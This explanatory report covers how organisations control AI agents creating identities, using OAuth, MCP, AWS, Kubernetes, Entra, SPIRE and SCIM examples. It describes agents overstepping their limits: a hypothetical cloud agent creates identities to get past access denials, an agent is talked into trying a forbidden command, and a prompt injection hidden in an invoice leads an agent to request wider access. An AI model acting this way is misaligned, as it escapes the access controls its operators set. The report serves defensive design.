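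Exa's *World AgentKit* explains how the company applies it. Exa sells web searches to AI agents and gives each verified person 100 free ones a month. The person registers the agent's digital wallet through World's app. When the agent requests a search, it signs a challenge with the wallet, and Exa looks the wallet up in a public register that returns an anonymous number for the person. All agents with that number share one allowance. Ten agents therefore get 100 free searches in total, and an agent can't increase that total by creating an eleventh. An agent also can't register a wallet without the person's verification, so a human has approved every identity that can use the allowance.

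After the free searches run out, the agent can pay for more. This is reasonable for a search engine, which can serve every paying customer, but it would not work for concert tickets or votes.

Browserbase, which rents out web browsers for agents to use, reserves some of them for agents backed by a person whom World has verified with a one-time biometric check. In October, Singal (2026) reported in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World was offering banks tools that include agent verification. These examples show that services can count people instead of agents, but they provide little evidence of how well the method resists determined fraud.

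Wallets also seem to offer less privacy than Adler and colleagues wanted. If an agent uses the same wallet at Exa and Browserbase, the two companies could compare addresses and link the owner's activity across both services, though the address alone would not reveal the owner's name.

The person behind an agent may not be supervising it. The check shows that somebody registered the wallet, but that person may not know what the agent is doing a month later. If the agent misbehaves, a service can withdraw the person's allowance even if it doesn't know whom to contact.

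## Why a complete ban is hard to keep

The simplest response to these risks would be an absolute ban, under which no AI agent may create a new identity, even when told to. This goes further than forbidding autonomous creation, because it also rules out creation under a standing rule. The ban is short and easy to audit, since any log entry that lists an agent as an identity's creator is a breach. The objections to it are mostly practical, and its defenders have decent replies to several of them.

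### Agents that start agents

Good practice calls for more identities. The Five Eyes agencies want every agent to have its own keys. Okta, which sells identity software, explains in *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) that if several agents share a key, a thief who finds it in one configuration file can reach every system that any of them uses it for.

Suppose a company bans its agents from creating identities, and those agents start 2,000 sub-agents a day. If an administrator spends three minutes on each identity request, approvals take 100 hours a day, which is full-time work for 12 or 13 people. Many sub-agents would need to finish their work before anyone had read the request. The company would probably let them share the parent agent's account instead, and its log would then record dozens of agents as one.

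Defenders of the ban can answer that agents may have their own identities without creating them. An administrator could create a stock of identities each morning, or a script could create one whenever an agent starts a sub-agent. The stock complies with the ban but will sometimes run out. The script is harder to reconcile with the ban because the agent's action still causes a new identity to be created, so a ban that allows it is no longer complete.

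### Identities that nobody meant to create

Agents can also create identities as a by-product of other work. In Dern's hypothetical example, which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, republished in March 2025, a cloud-cost agent reaches that point gradually. At first it can only read billing data and monitoring logs on Azure and suggest savings. Its suggestions are good, so the developers let it shut down or shrink underused machines itself. By mistake, they also let it change access control policies.

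Some machines and databases then deny the agent access. It requests more permissions from Azure's identity service, creates a new identity and uses that to finish the job. The new identity remains afterward because nobody knew the agent could create identities, so nobody wrote code to delete them. The agent repeats this whenever it needs access, and eventually starts reusing old identities because that is more efficient. By then the security team can hardly tell which identities are active or who created them.

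Dern cites no real case and says only that such misconfigurations are common. The example also overstates the importance of the new identities. As with roles on AWS, the danger comes from the power to change access policies. The agent could probably have used that power to grant itself the access, which a ban on creating identities would not have prevented.

Dern's remedy is least privilege, which defenders of a ban would reasonably recommend too. But a written ban without enforcement would have failed here, because the developers thought they were already complying.

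A technical block would have worked better, and Microsoft's directory now has one. According to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users*, the directory returns an error if anyone tries to give an agent identity permission to create other agent identities, create blueprints or manage applications in general. Microsoft explains that many powerful permissions rest on the assumption of "a human administrator with careful intent".

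This is close to a working ban, but it covers only identities that are recorded as agents in the directory. It does not cover an agent that runs under an ordinary service account or an employee's login, as many still do. The block also applies to directory permissions, so it might not stop an agent from switching on a cloud resource that comes with its own identity.

### Software that registers itself

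Software sometimes creates an identity because a technical standard provides for it. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program act on a person's account at a service without knowing the password. The service has to identify the program making each request, so each program, called a client, needs an identifier there. Developers traditionally registered their programs by hand. *OAuth 2.0 Dynamic Client Registration Protocol* (RFC 7591; Richer, Jones and colleagues, 2015) defined a way for programs to register themselves.

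The program sends the server a description of itself, such as its name, its logo and the addresses to which the server may return users after they log in. The server registers the program and sends back an identifier and, if the program needs one, a secret. A server with open registration accepts requests from any software. A server with protected registration requires a token, which a developer usually gets in advance through a website. The program can add a signed statement in which its developer or a third party vouches for the description.

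Without such a statement, the server has to treat the whole description as the program's own claim, and a rogue program can use a legitimate one's name and logo. Registrations also pile up. A program that runs inside a web page may have nowhere to store its identifier, so it registers again each time the page loads and leaves behind what Richer and colleagues call "dead client identifiers". They suggest letting old registrations expire. The damage is limited because a registered program normally still needs a person's approval before it can access anyone's data.

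An absolute ban on AI systems creating identities would apply even to routine software registration. When an agent connects to a new tool through the Model Context Protocol, the software around the model may register with the tool's server before the model has done anything. To comply with the ban, a company would have to register every program with every server by hand, which could mean 1,200 registrations for 30 programs and 40 servers.

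The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol moves away from self-registration. Under the protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), a program should use an identifier registered in advance if it has one, and otherwise a Client ID Metadata Document. It should register dynamically only if the server doesn't support such documents, and ask the user for the details if nothing else works.

A Client ID Metadata Document is a small file on the web whose address serves as the program's identifier. The server fetches the file and checks that the identifier in it exactly matches the file's address. It also checks that the file lists the address where the program will have users returned. The server then shows the user a consent page with the program's name. The same identifier works at every server that supports the method, so the company in the example could publish 30 files instead of making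 1,200 registrations. The identifier also gives an investigator who finds a suspicious program a domain name to start from.

Dynamic registration still works, and Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) gives late July 2027 as the earliest date it could be removed. It will take a while to disappear from a protocol this popular, whose main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to its release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

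The protocol's maintainers no longer want new software to rely on registering itself, which defenders of a ban can fairly take as support. But the new method also makes it easier for a program to create its own identifier, which RFC 7591 forbids, partly to stop servers from tracking one installation by comparing records. Anyone who can publish a metadata document on the web can create an identifier, and that could include an agent with access to a web server. Server operators can limit this by accepting only identifiers from domains they trust.

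### Borrowed logins at US banks

An agent without an account of its own can often use somebody else's. Mills reported in *Scoop* (Axios, 22 October 2026) that major US banks were finding outside AI agents in customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent permission and a login, although most banks require people to log in themselves. Mills told CBS News that many cases would involve customers handing over a username or password (*AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, 2026). In other cases, agents contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of the customer's instructions.

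A bank that receives the right password has little reason to suspect an agent. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell whether the customer had authorised an agent or the agent had got in on its own. Agents that work through a web browser make this worse. South points out that they bypass the controls services place on direct connections between programs.

If a customer's AI agent had its own login, the bank could let it see balances but not make payments, and could switch it off without affecting the customer. If the agent uses the customer's login, the bank may have to lock the customer out to stop it. A company has the same problem when an agent uses an employee's account. Its security team might notice a new account, but probably not one more login by someone who logs in every day.

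The reports suggest that people will lend an agent their own logins when it is useful and has no suitable login of its own. A company that refuses its agents new identities should expect some of its staff to do this. The reports do not show that a ban on creating identities led agents to borrow logins. The customers lent theirs because they wanted help with their money, and no agent in these reports is known to have created an identity. Most of Mills's sources are unnamed, and Morgan Stanley, which those sources say has begun blocking outside agents, denies having seen "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

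A defender of the ban would also forbid agents from borrowing identities, and banks are trying this. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi does not allow outside agents to log in to customers' accounts. Bank of America is limiting them until it has worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. The banks have also told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more, so security is not their only concern. But a bank can only block the agents it recognises, and recognising them is difficult.

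A rule against borrowing identities is easier to keep if there is a legitimate alternative. Citi's customers can still give some outside services read-only access to their account information. The brokerage Robinhood goes further by offering separate accounts for agents, though the customer bears the risk. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, these accounts isolate the funds, set limits and include a kill switch.

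A separate identity does not automatically make an agent visible. According to Microsoft, actions by agent identities appear under service principals in its directory's audit logs, and actions by agents' user accounts appear under users. An administrator has to look up the identifier to find out that an agent was involved.

### When opening accounts is the job

Some legitimate tasks consist largely of opening accounts. A manager may ask an agent to get everything ready for a new employee, who needs a mailbox, a payroll login and access to the team's files. A purchasing department may ask an agent to order parts from a supplier whose website only sells to registered buyers. In both cases somebody with authority wants the account to exist, so its creation is not autonomous, but an absolute ban would still forbid it.

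Defenders of a complete ban have a good answer for new employees, because companies automated account creation long before they had AI agents. South describes SCIM, a standard for creating, changing and removing accounts as the personnel system records people joining, moving and leaving. An agent could collect the new employee's details and draft a welcome message while the existing software opens the accounts.

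Having separate software open accounts is safer than letting the agent do it. A fraudster might write to the agent, posing as a manager, and ask for an account for a contractor who doesn't exist. If the agent can open accounts, one convincing email may be enough. The email won't work if the software opens accounts only for people in the personnel system and the agent can't add people to that system.

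A complete ban on agents creating accounts is harder to keep when a company registers with many suppliers. Every supplier's website has its own form, and people want to give agents the work of filling in unfamiliar forms. A company that takes on ten new suppliers a month can have an employee press the final button each time, but a company that deals with hundreds will want a rule about which suppliers the agent may register with, and in whose name.

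### Asking for an identity and issuing one

A policy can resolve most of this dispute by letting agents request identities but forbidding them to issue identities to themselves or anyone else. A separate system, which the agent cannot alter, checks each request against the rules and creates the identity if the request complies. Sub-agents can then get identities in seconds, and the onboarding agent can request accounts that depend on a personnel record. The cloud-cost agent could have requested access to the remaining machines, and somebody would then have learned of the request.

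Okta describes a demonstration in its own laboratory in which a security analyst asked an agent to investigate a server that the agent had no standing access to. The analyst logged in, and the agent obtained a token that named both of them. A separate access system checked the token against its policy, issued a short-lived certificate and created a temporary account on the server. It removed the account when the session ended. Getting from the analyst's browser to the server took 37 seconds, and the agent never held a key it could read.

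The same demonstration gives a reason not to leave the decision to the model. The tester asked the agent to analyse a map of a program's memory, which was outside its permitted work but sounded plausible for an investigation. After a few attempts the agent agreed to try, but a fixed rule on the server blocked the command. This is a single example from a vendor and involved a command rather than a new identity, but if a person can talk an agent into trying one forbidden action, they can probably talk it into trying others.

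In Microsoft's directory, likewise, the blueprint can create agent identities and the agents themselves cannot.

Separating the requester of an identity from its issuer is not enough if the issuer never refuses. Open registration under RFC 7591 has this separation, yet it produces the anonymous clients that South calls a critical flaw. The issuer needs grounds for refusing, and it has to base its decision on something other than the agent's description of itself, such as a personnel record, a sponsor's approval or a limit set in advance.

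### Cases the distinction leaves open

Some identities have no issuer, because an agent can generate a pair of cryptographic keys by itself. A company's own systems can refuse such keys, but on a public blockchain an agent needs only the keys to receive and send money. The only way to enforce a ban there is to keep the agent from using the blockchain at all.

An outside service issues its own accounts, and the agent's employer doesn't control the service. The service may check whether an applicant has an email address, but it has no reason to check whether the applicant's company wanted the account. The company would have to add its own approval step before the sign-up form, and an agent with an open internet connection could bypass that step.

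Identities created as by-products also make a ban awkward, because the agent asks only for a virtual machine and the identity comes with it. The company could treat every request for such a machine as a request for an identity too, provided that its administrators know which resources come with one.

The issuing system may also be less separate from the agents than it looks. Many companies keep their access rules as code, and AI agents now write a lot of code. An agent that maintains those rules could propose a change that would allow its next request, so a person needs to review such changes even if nobody reviews the individual requests. The issuer's keys matter as well. Compass Security (2026) points out that a Microsoft blueprint holds the credentials for all the agent identities under it, so anyone who obtains those credentials may be able to affect every identity. If an agent runs in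 the same program that stores the credentials, it may not be separate from the issuer in practice.

Issuing systems can also have flaws. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a flaw in Microsoft's directory let administrators of agent identities take over unrelated service principals by making themselves owners and adding their own credentials. Before Microsoft fixed the flaw, an agent working under such an administrator's login could presumably have done the same.

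The issuer might also be a second AI model, which the wording of AC-2 seems to allow. The first agent could not alter that model but might be able to persuade it. The second model would be useful for rejecting bad requests before they reach a person, but it is a poor choice for giving final approval to requests that the fixed rules would not allow.

The hardest question is how broad the issuing rule should be. South notes that authorising a flexible agent in advance conflicts with least privilege, because nobody knows yet what it will need. Suppose a rule lets a coding agent have up to 50 sub-agents that can read the company's source code. If a typical task needs three, the rule allows 47 more identities than necessary. If the company lowers the limit to three, a person has to review every request for more, and there is again a risk that they will approve requests by reflex.

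## Issuing an identity at an agent's request

Letting agents request identities is safe only if the issuer has good grounds for refusing and the identities eventually end. Otsuka and colleagues found no single standard that covers the whole life of an agent's identity, so an organisation must assemble a procedure from several products. The procedure described here covers identities in the organisation's own directory or cloud.

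### From request to expiry

Suppose a retailer's accounting agent has to find duplicate orders in the September sales records and plans to have a sub-agent read them. The sub-agent will need an identity.

1. The accounting agent sends the issuer a request that states a purpose (find duplicate orders), a scope (read the orders table and write one report) and a duration (two hours). Without these, the sub-agent might well get its parent's full access with no end date, and a later reviewer would have nothing to compare its activity with.
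2. A policy engine, which is a program that compares requests with written rules, checks the request. It runs where the agent cannot change its code, its rules or the records it consults, so the agent cannot approve itself.
3. A person decides on the riskier classes of request, which the company has listed in advance. This catches unusual requests that a rule written for ordinary cases would let through.
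4. The issuer creates the identity and attaches a sponsor, a permission ceiling and an expiry. With a sponsor, the identity is not orphaned from the start. The ceiling stops a careless grant next week from giving the sub-agent power that nobody considered today. The expiry ends the identity even if the agent crashes before cleaning up.
5. The registry records the identity before anyone can use it. If the issuer activated the identity first and then failed, the company would have a working identity that appears on no list.
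6. When the two hours are nearly over, the agent lets the identity expire or applies for a renewal, explaining what it still has to do. Automatic renewal would turn a two-hour identity into a permanent one.

The retailer might let the policy engine approve any identity that can only read sales figures and lasts a few hours. A person would decide on requests for identities that could change a live system, read personal data, spend money or contact outsiders. The engine should refuse some requests outright, such as one for the power to change access rules.

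An approval should cover only the request that the approver saw. If the agent later wants a different table or a longer period, it needs a new approval. Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe one such system, SUDP, in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research. SUDP ties the user's approval to a standardised description of one operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches the description. Zhou and Zhang also warn that an approval can become outdated while an agent works, for instance when a report's intended recipient changes jobs.

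The registry entry for the sub-agent might look like this:

| Field | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Requested by | Accounting agent | The agent's own credential |
| Purpose | Find duplicate orders | The agent's request |
| Scope | Read September orders, write one report | The request, after the policy check |
| Sponsor | Head of accounts | The accounting agent's registry entry |
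| Ceiling | Sales data only | Company policy |
| Expiry | 16:00 today | The issuer, within the policy's maximum |
| Approved by | Rule for short read-only tasks | The policy engine |

When an agent requests a new identity, it supplies only the identity's purpose, scope and duration. It cannot name its sponsor, because it could then choose someone who never reads their notifications.

### Separate approval for creation and for permissions

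Creating a sub-agent and letting it read customer records are separate decisions, and different people know enough to make them. The head of accounts knows whether the sub-agent is useful, while the person in charge of the customer database knows how sensitive the records are and who else has access to them.

*Who should approve creation and permission grants for a new agent identity?*, from NHIMG, an industry group for non-human identities, recommends that the identity team and the application's owners approve creation, and that the owner of each resource approve access to it. According to NHIMG, teams usually miss the growth of permissions when one person controls both decisions. This is partly because a company creates an identity once but may add permissions to it for months, and a colleague who sees an approved identity may assume that someone has already considered any further permissions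 it needs. Separate approvals make each addition a new decision with its own record.

Two approvals also take more time than one, as NHIMG acknowledges. Where software creates identities too fast for anyone to review them, it suggests that people approve the policy in advance instead of each identity. For example, the owner of the orders table could give one-time approval to a rule that lets accounting sub-agents read the table for up to two hours. The rule should have a review date, since it may outlast the reason for it. NHIMG also warns that the separation tends to fail in automated software pipelines, where teams bypass approvals to save time.

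### Permission ceilings on AWS

AWS calls its permission ceiling a permissions boundary. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* explains that a boundary grants no permissions by itself. A role can do only what its ordinary policies and its boundary both allow. If the policies allow access to sales and payroll data and the boundary allows access to sales and marketing data, the role can access only the sales data.

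A condition in a policy can make the boundary compulsory. The following policy lets its holder create roles whose names begin with "agents/", and only if each new role has the boundary "AgentCeiling":

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": {
    "Sid": "CreateCappedAgentRoles",
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "iam:CreateRole",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/agents/*",
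    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {
        "iam:PermissionsBoundary": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:policy/AgentCeiling"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

AWS publishes a similar sample for developers who create roles for their applications. In the procedure above, the company would attach the policy to the issuer. Even a faulty issuer could then create only capped roles, unless another policy gave it broader permission to create them.

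The company must also prevent the issuer from removing boundaries or editing the "AgentCeiling" policy. AWS's *DeleteRolePermissionsBoundary* warns that removing a boundary can increase a role's permissions. The issuer's permission to attach policies to existing roles needs the same condition as its permission to create roles.

AWS illustrates this with an administrator, María, who lets a colleague, Zhang, create users. Zhang forgets to attach the boundary to his first user, Nikhil, and AWS refuses the request until he adds it. The rule therefore works even when the person creating the identity forgets the instructions.

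In the same example, Zhang cannot use the company's file storage, but he can create a user who can. AWS acknowledges that María is in effect trusting him with the storage. The boundary limits the new identity to permissions that María chose, which may exceed Zhang's own. This is convenient for an issuer because it does not need to hold the permissions it hands out. But an agent with this policy could create a role more powerful than itself and then use it, which would be dangerous, so a company should not attach the policy to its agents.

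A boundary also has a less obvious gap, because the owner of a resource on AWS can grant access through the resource's own policy. Nikhil's boundary does not mention the service that stores the company's passwords, but he can still read a password if the policy on it grants him access by name. He still cannot reach the company's log storage, because his boundary explicitly denies it. Boundaries limit roles more strictly than users, but a grant to a particular session of a role gets past the boundary in the same way. The boundary for agents should therefore explicitly deny whatever no agent may ever access, not merely omit it.

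### The Kubernetes rule

Kubernetes, which companies use to run programs across many machines, has a stricter rule. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, you can create a role, change it or give it to someone only if you already have every permission in it, over at least the same part of the system. This rule is a form of attenuation and would make Zhang's storage user impossible.

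An issuer that had to follow this rule would need every permission that any agent might receive, which would make it very powerful. Kubernetes therefore has two exceptions. Someone with the "escalate" permission can write roles containing permissions they don't hold, and someone with the "bind" permission can grant particular roles without holding the permissions in them. An administrator can limit "bind" to a short list of named roles. An issuer that can grant only three harmless roles is a much better design than one with "escalate".

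New service accounts in Kubernetes start with almost no permissions, which fits the separation of creating accounts from granting permissions. But that separation covers only the editing of roles. The standard "edit" role does not let its holder view or change roles, yet the holder can start a program under any service account in the same namespace (a subdivision of the system). An agent with "edit" can therefore use the permissions of the most powerful service account there without creating anything. Putting agents in their own namespace, with no powerful accounts, removes most of this risk. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* adds that members of one superuser group bypass these permission checks, so no agent or issuer should belong to it.

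### Switching creation off on Google Cloud

On Google Cloud, an organisation can switch off the creation of service accounts in one project or in all projects. Google Cloud's *Restrict IAM service account usage* presents this as a way to centralise the accounts without limiting what else developers can do. The organisation creates all service accounts in one central project and attaches them to machines in other projects. To control agents, it could leave creation on only in the project where the issuer works. An agent that tried to create an account in any other project would get an error, whatever led it to try.

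A separate setting stops people and programs from creating new keys for service accounts, and another stops them from uploading keys. A company needs both of these as well as the setting that blocks new accounts, since an agent that cannot create an account may still be able to add a key to an old one. None of the three settings is retroactive, so existing accounts and keys continue to work.

The block also affects identities that come with other services. If an agent tries to enable virtual machines in a project for the first time, the attempt fails because Google cannot create the default service account. This is useful because that account automatically receives a role that Google Cloud describes as highly privileged. (A separate setting, which Google strongly recommends, stops the automatic grant.) When a team needs such a service, Google advises lifting the block, enabling the service,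 creating any other accounts the project needs and restoring the block. While the block is lifted, any agent with permission to create accounts could do so, and those accounts would remain after the block is restored. An administrator should compare the list of accounts before and after the change.

### Blueprints and sponsors in Microsoft's directory

Microsoft builds more of the procedure into its directory, Entra, than the other two cloud companies build into the settings described above. Entra creates agent identities from blueprints, which can do nothing in Entra except create and remove those identities. According to Microsoft, a blueprint can list the permissions its agents need, but the list has no effect until an administrator consents.

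Administrators can also make permissions inheritable, so that one consent covers every identity created from the blueprint, including later ones. New identities then receive those permissions on creation, which undoes some of the separation between the two approvals. Inheritance is reasonable for permissions that every agent of that type needs and that would do little harm if misused.

For further access, an agent can request an "access package", a bundle of group memberships, permissions and directory roles. According to Microsoft, the request goes to designated approvers, and the access can have an end date. As that date approaches, the agent's sponsor is notified and can ask for an extension, which may require a new approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the access ends, but the identity and any permissions it inherited remain. An inattentive sponsor may therefore interrupt an agent's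 work, but this is much safer than leaving the access in place.

Microsoft Entra requires a sponsor for every new blueprint and agent identity. The sponsor decides whether the agent is still needed, while an optional owner manages its technical settings. When a sponsor leaves the company, sponsorship passes to their manager. In *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities*, a May 2026 post, Microsoft restricts which groups can be sponsors so that administrators can quickly find out who is responsible for an agent.

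An agent identity can have up to 100 sponsors, five of which can be groups, and every member of a sponsoring group has a sponsor's rights. If 300 people can switch an agent off, each may assume that somebody else is watching it. A company can avoid this by setting its own rule that one named person is primarily responsible for the agent.

A person can also become a sponsor without noticing. If a program creates an identity on behalf of a signed-in user and names no sponsor, Entra generally makes that user the sponsor. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, from entradiff, an independent tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation, also lists a setting that lets any user in the organisation create blueprints. With that setting on, an agent working under an employee's login could presumably create a blueprint, and the directory would record the employee as its sponsor. Companies that want the procedure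 to be effective should leave the setting off.

Microsoft says that AI coding assistants asked to build an agent often create a standard application registration, because that is the traditional way to give software an identity. The sponsor rules don't apply to these registrations. Microsoft suggests adding a paragraph of instructions to a file that the assistant reads. This probably helps, but it depends on the assistant following the instructions, whereas withholding permission to register applications does not.

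### One-hour identities with SPIRE

SPIFFE is an open standard for naming running programs, and SPIRE is software that issues identities under it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes a central server with a registry, in which each entry pairs a name with the conditions a program must meet to receive it. A helper on every machine first proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with a document the server checks with AWS. When a program on that machine requests an identity, the helper gets information about the program from the operating system and compares it with the registry.

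*SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) gives the example of a payments service that receives its name only if it runs in a particular group of AWS machines, in the "payments" part of a Kubernetes system, under a particular service account and from one specific software image. The service presents no password and makes no claim about itself. Other parties vouch for what it is, which is called attestation. This gives an issuer more reliable evidence than an agent's own description.

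The certificates last an hour by default, so a stolen one soon becomes useless. But SPIRE replaces each certificate before it expires for as long as the program is running and the registry entry exists, so the one-hour limit does not end an identity that the company no longer needs. To do that, the registry entry needs its own end date.

According to Vega, SPIRE only establishes a program's identity and leaves permissions to other systems. If ten copies of an agent meet the same conditions, all ten receive the same name, so a company that wants to tell them apart has to write narrower conditions. An agent that has read hostile instructions still passes every check, because it is running from the same image on the same machine.

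### The arithmetic of expiry

If agents create identities at a steady rate, the number active at any time is the rate multiplied by the lifetime. At 20 new identities an hour, about 20 are active if each lasts an hour, and about 160 if each lasts eight hours. If none expires, there are 14,400 after 30 days (20 × 24 × 30), and the number keeps rising. One administrator can look through a list of 20, but a list of 14,400 is too long to expect anyone to read.

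If one identity in a hundred has no expiry, perhaps because a developer needed it for a test, the company gains one permanent identity every five hours. It has 20 after 100 hours, as many as the legitimate live ones, and 144 after 30 days. The issuer should therefore refuse to create an identity without an end date, and an agent with a long task should renew its identity.

Rules that remove inactive identities are a weak substitute. entradiff reports that Microsoft is previewing a policy that notifies owners after 60 days without activity, disables the identity after 90 days and deletes it after 455. If agents used 20 new identities an hour and abandoned each one after an hour, about 43,200 abandoned identities would be enabled at any time, and another 175,200 would be disabled and awaiting deletion. The policy is useful for catching identities that other controls miss, but administrators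 have to switch it on.

Google Cloud says that service account keys never expire by default, but an organisation can set a lifetime from one hour to 90 days for new ones. At 20 new keys an hour, a one-hour lifetime leaves up to 20 keys working at once, and a 90-day lifetime leaves up to 43,200.

Expiry keeps the number of live identities low only while the request rate stays normal. If a fault makes an agent request 1,000 identities an hour and each expires after an hour, about 1,000 will be live at once. A quota of 40 live identities, twice the agent's usual need, would stop this, and the refused requests would alert somebody to the fault. A quota without expiry works badly because old identities use it up. At 20 new identities an hour, a Microsoft blueprint would reach its limit of 250 in twelve and a half hours and then refuse legitimate requests too.

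A quota on live identities still lets an agent go through a great many of them. With 40 places and a one-hour lifetime, it can use 960 a day, and more if it can end identities early to free their places. The company should add a daily limit if other systems give each new identity a fresh allowance. Quotas should also apply to the sponsor or to the whole family of agents. If every sub-agent brings its own quota of 40, the limit grows with each one. (A quota also makes it easier to predict what the agents could ever gain access to, as the theory of access control shows.)

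### One registry for many services

A registry is of little use if the services where agents work lack the information in it. SCIM, which already keeps employees' accounts up to date across services, could do the same for agents' records. *AI Agent Resource Extension for the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM)* (Wahl, Zollner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record type for agents that requires a display name, a unique user name and a field that marks the agent as active or inactive.

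The proposal makes the owner field optional, and its sample agent, a helper for tour guides, has no owner. An owner can also be another agent. A company could therefore follow the proposal exactly and still have agents that no person is responsible for. It should make the field compulsory in its own registry and require every chain of owners to end with a person.

*SCIM Agent Governance Extension* (Kushwaha, 2026) proposes an addition that comes closer to the procedure described here. A new agent normally starts as "established", meaning it exists but cannot log in until someone activates it. Each record can have a start and an end date, which the service checks whenever the agent logs in or needs a new credential, so the agent loses access on time even if nobody updates the record. If the company suspects an attack, it can mark an agent as "quarantined", which blocks all access and preserves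 the record for investigators. An "archived" agent can never return. Kushwaha also recommends that no agent receive broader authority than the agent responsible for it, unless local policy permits the exception and the company audits it.

Both proposals are individual drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards, and neither is a standard yet. Such drafts expire after six months unless renewed. *SCIM Agents and Agentic Applications Extension* (Abbey and Cohen, 2025), an earlier attempt, has already expired, and the draft by Wahl and colleagues expires on 7 December 2026. A company building a registry now should store these fields in its own format and expect to convert them later.

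### How many organisations could do this

An organisation cannot set a ceiling or an expiry for an agent that has no identity of its own. Based on a figure that Otsuka and colleagues quote from another publication, only about a fifth of organisations can apply this procedure. The share that requires approval, a sponsor and an end date is probably much smaller. The figure is a rough guide at best, because Otsuka and colleagues do not give the sample size or say who sponsored the research.

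NHIMG states that 97% of non-human identities have excessive privileges, but it does not give the sample size or define "excessive" there. The group also promotes better management of such identities. The figure may be right, but it is weak support for a budget request.

According to entradiff, Microsoft began automatically moving agents built with its Copilot Studio tool onto agent identities in September 2026. Many organisations will therefore soon have separate identities for their agents without having decided who approves those identities.

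### Approvers who click through

At 20 requests an hour, agents make 480 a day, far more than one person can read. Microsoft says manual oversight is impossible once an organisation has thousands or millions of agents, and Otsuka and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about asking people for consent on their own devices. If rules settle 95% of the requests, 24 a day remain. At three minutes each, they take a little over an hour to review. One person can review them carefully, but perhaps not every day for a year.

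The best protection is to send people fewer requests. Zhou and Zhang describe two research systems that do this. Janus applies a user's standing rules first and can consult the user about whatever the rules do not approve. Prudentia steers the agent towards plans that need fewer approvals. Prudentia's approach is attractive because an agent can often finish a task in several ways, some of which need no new identity.

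Approvers are probably least careful with renewals, since the request looks the same as last time and nothing went wrong then. Microsoft recommends that sponsors confirm every six to twelve months that each agent is still needed, but a sponsor with 40 agents can confirm them all in a minute without checking any of them. Showing sponsors which permissions each agent has used since the last review, and proposing to remove the rest, would help.

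A company can also test its approvers. Once a week, it could insert a request that a careful person would refuse, such as payroll access for a spelling checker, and track how many of these are approved. If approvers accept most of them, the approval step provides very little protection, and the company should narrow the rules instead.

### The issuer as a target

An attacker who controls the issuer can create identities instead of stealing them one at a time. Vega explains that someone who breaks into the SPIRE server's database could register their own programs, or add their own keys to the list that other programs trust. If the server relies on a higher certificate authority, an attacker who takes over that authority compromises every identity beneath it. Vega recommends using several smaller domains with different authorities, so that one break-in does not expose the whole company.

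Limits set outside the issuer also reduce the damage. With the AWS policy above, someone who stole the issuer's credentials could create only roles under the ceiling and could not raise it. The registry should send its log to a system that the issuer cannot write to. Otherwise, an attacker could create an identity and delete the evidence.

Short lifetimes also make the system depend more on the issuer staying available. If identities last an hour and are issued at a steady rate, half will have expired 30 minutes after the issuer stops renewing them, and all will have expired after an hour. An attacker could cause such an outage by flooding the server with false requests, an attack that Vega considers. Running several servers makes an outage less likely. Without them, operators will face strong pressure after the first long outage to issue identities that last a month.

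### Well-formed requests with bad intentions

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads. Suppose a supplier's invoice contains white text on a white background, telling the accounting agent that it needs a sub-agent with access to customer addresses to check the delivery details. The agent sends the issuer a request with a plausible purpose, a modest scope and a duration of one hour. The request is complete and the agent's credential is genuine, so it may pass the policy engine's checks.

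Zhou and Zhang say that information can influence a decision without granting authority. The agent can learn from the invoice what the supplier delivered, but the invoice should not widen the agent's access. To apply this principle, the issuer can compare the agent's request with the task that a person originally assigned, using the company's records rather than the agent's account of the task. For example, an agent assigned to "find duplicate orders" does not need customer addresses. The comparison is harder when the task is broad, such as "sort out the September accounts".

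The company could also send a request to a person whenever the agent has recently read outside material. This would catch the invoice, but an accounting agent reads invoices all day, so the rule could bring back the approver's 480 requests. The rule makes more sense if it is limited to requests that also involve sensitive data.

An attacker can also use the purpose field to influence the approver. If the agent copies the attacker's wording into the field, the approver will read a justification that the attacker wrote. If the approver is another AI model, the text may also contain instructions for that model. A fixed list of purposes avoids both problems but gives the approver less detail.

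### Harm within the ceiling

An agent can also do damage while staying within its permissions. Otsuka and colleagues note that a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. For example, the sub-agent that looks for duplicate orders might mark 3,000 genuine orders as duplicates in its report, and another program might then cancel them. This could happen even if the sub-agent's permissions were correct and its identity expired on time. Expiry does not undo such mistakes, so the company also needs a way to check and reverse what agents do.

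A shared ceiling is often looser than it looks, because it has to allow whatever the most demanding type of agent needs. If 30 types share one ceiling, the other 29 could receive those permissions too. Separate ceilings for a few broad types are tighter and still manageable.

Ceilings also apply to only one identity at a time. Suppose one sub-agent can read customer records but cannot contact anyone outside the company, and another can send email but cannot read customer records. Each is safe alone, but a parent that controls both can have the first pass the records to the second, which sends them out. The issuer should therefore check a new request against the permissions that the parent and its other sub-agents already have. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents that tracks the history of a session and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. A simpler rule might be enough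 for the retailer: no family of agents may be able to both read customer records and send email outside the company.

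## Tracing and revoking identities in a chain of agents

An issuer will sometimes approve an identity it should have refused. Someone then has to find everything that followed, because the new agent may have started others. If each agent starts five more, the first one has 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 descendants within three levels. An administrator who takes two minutes to revoke each identity would need over five hours, and any agents still running could create more in the meantime.

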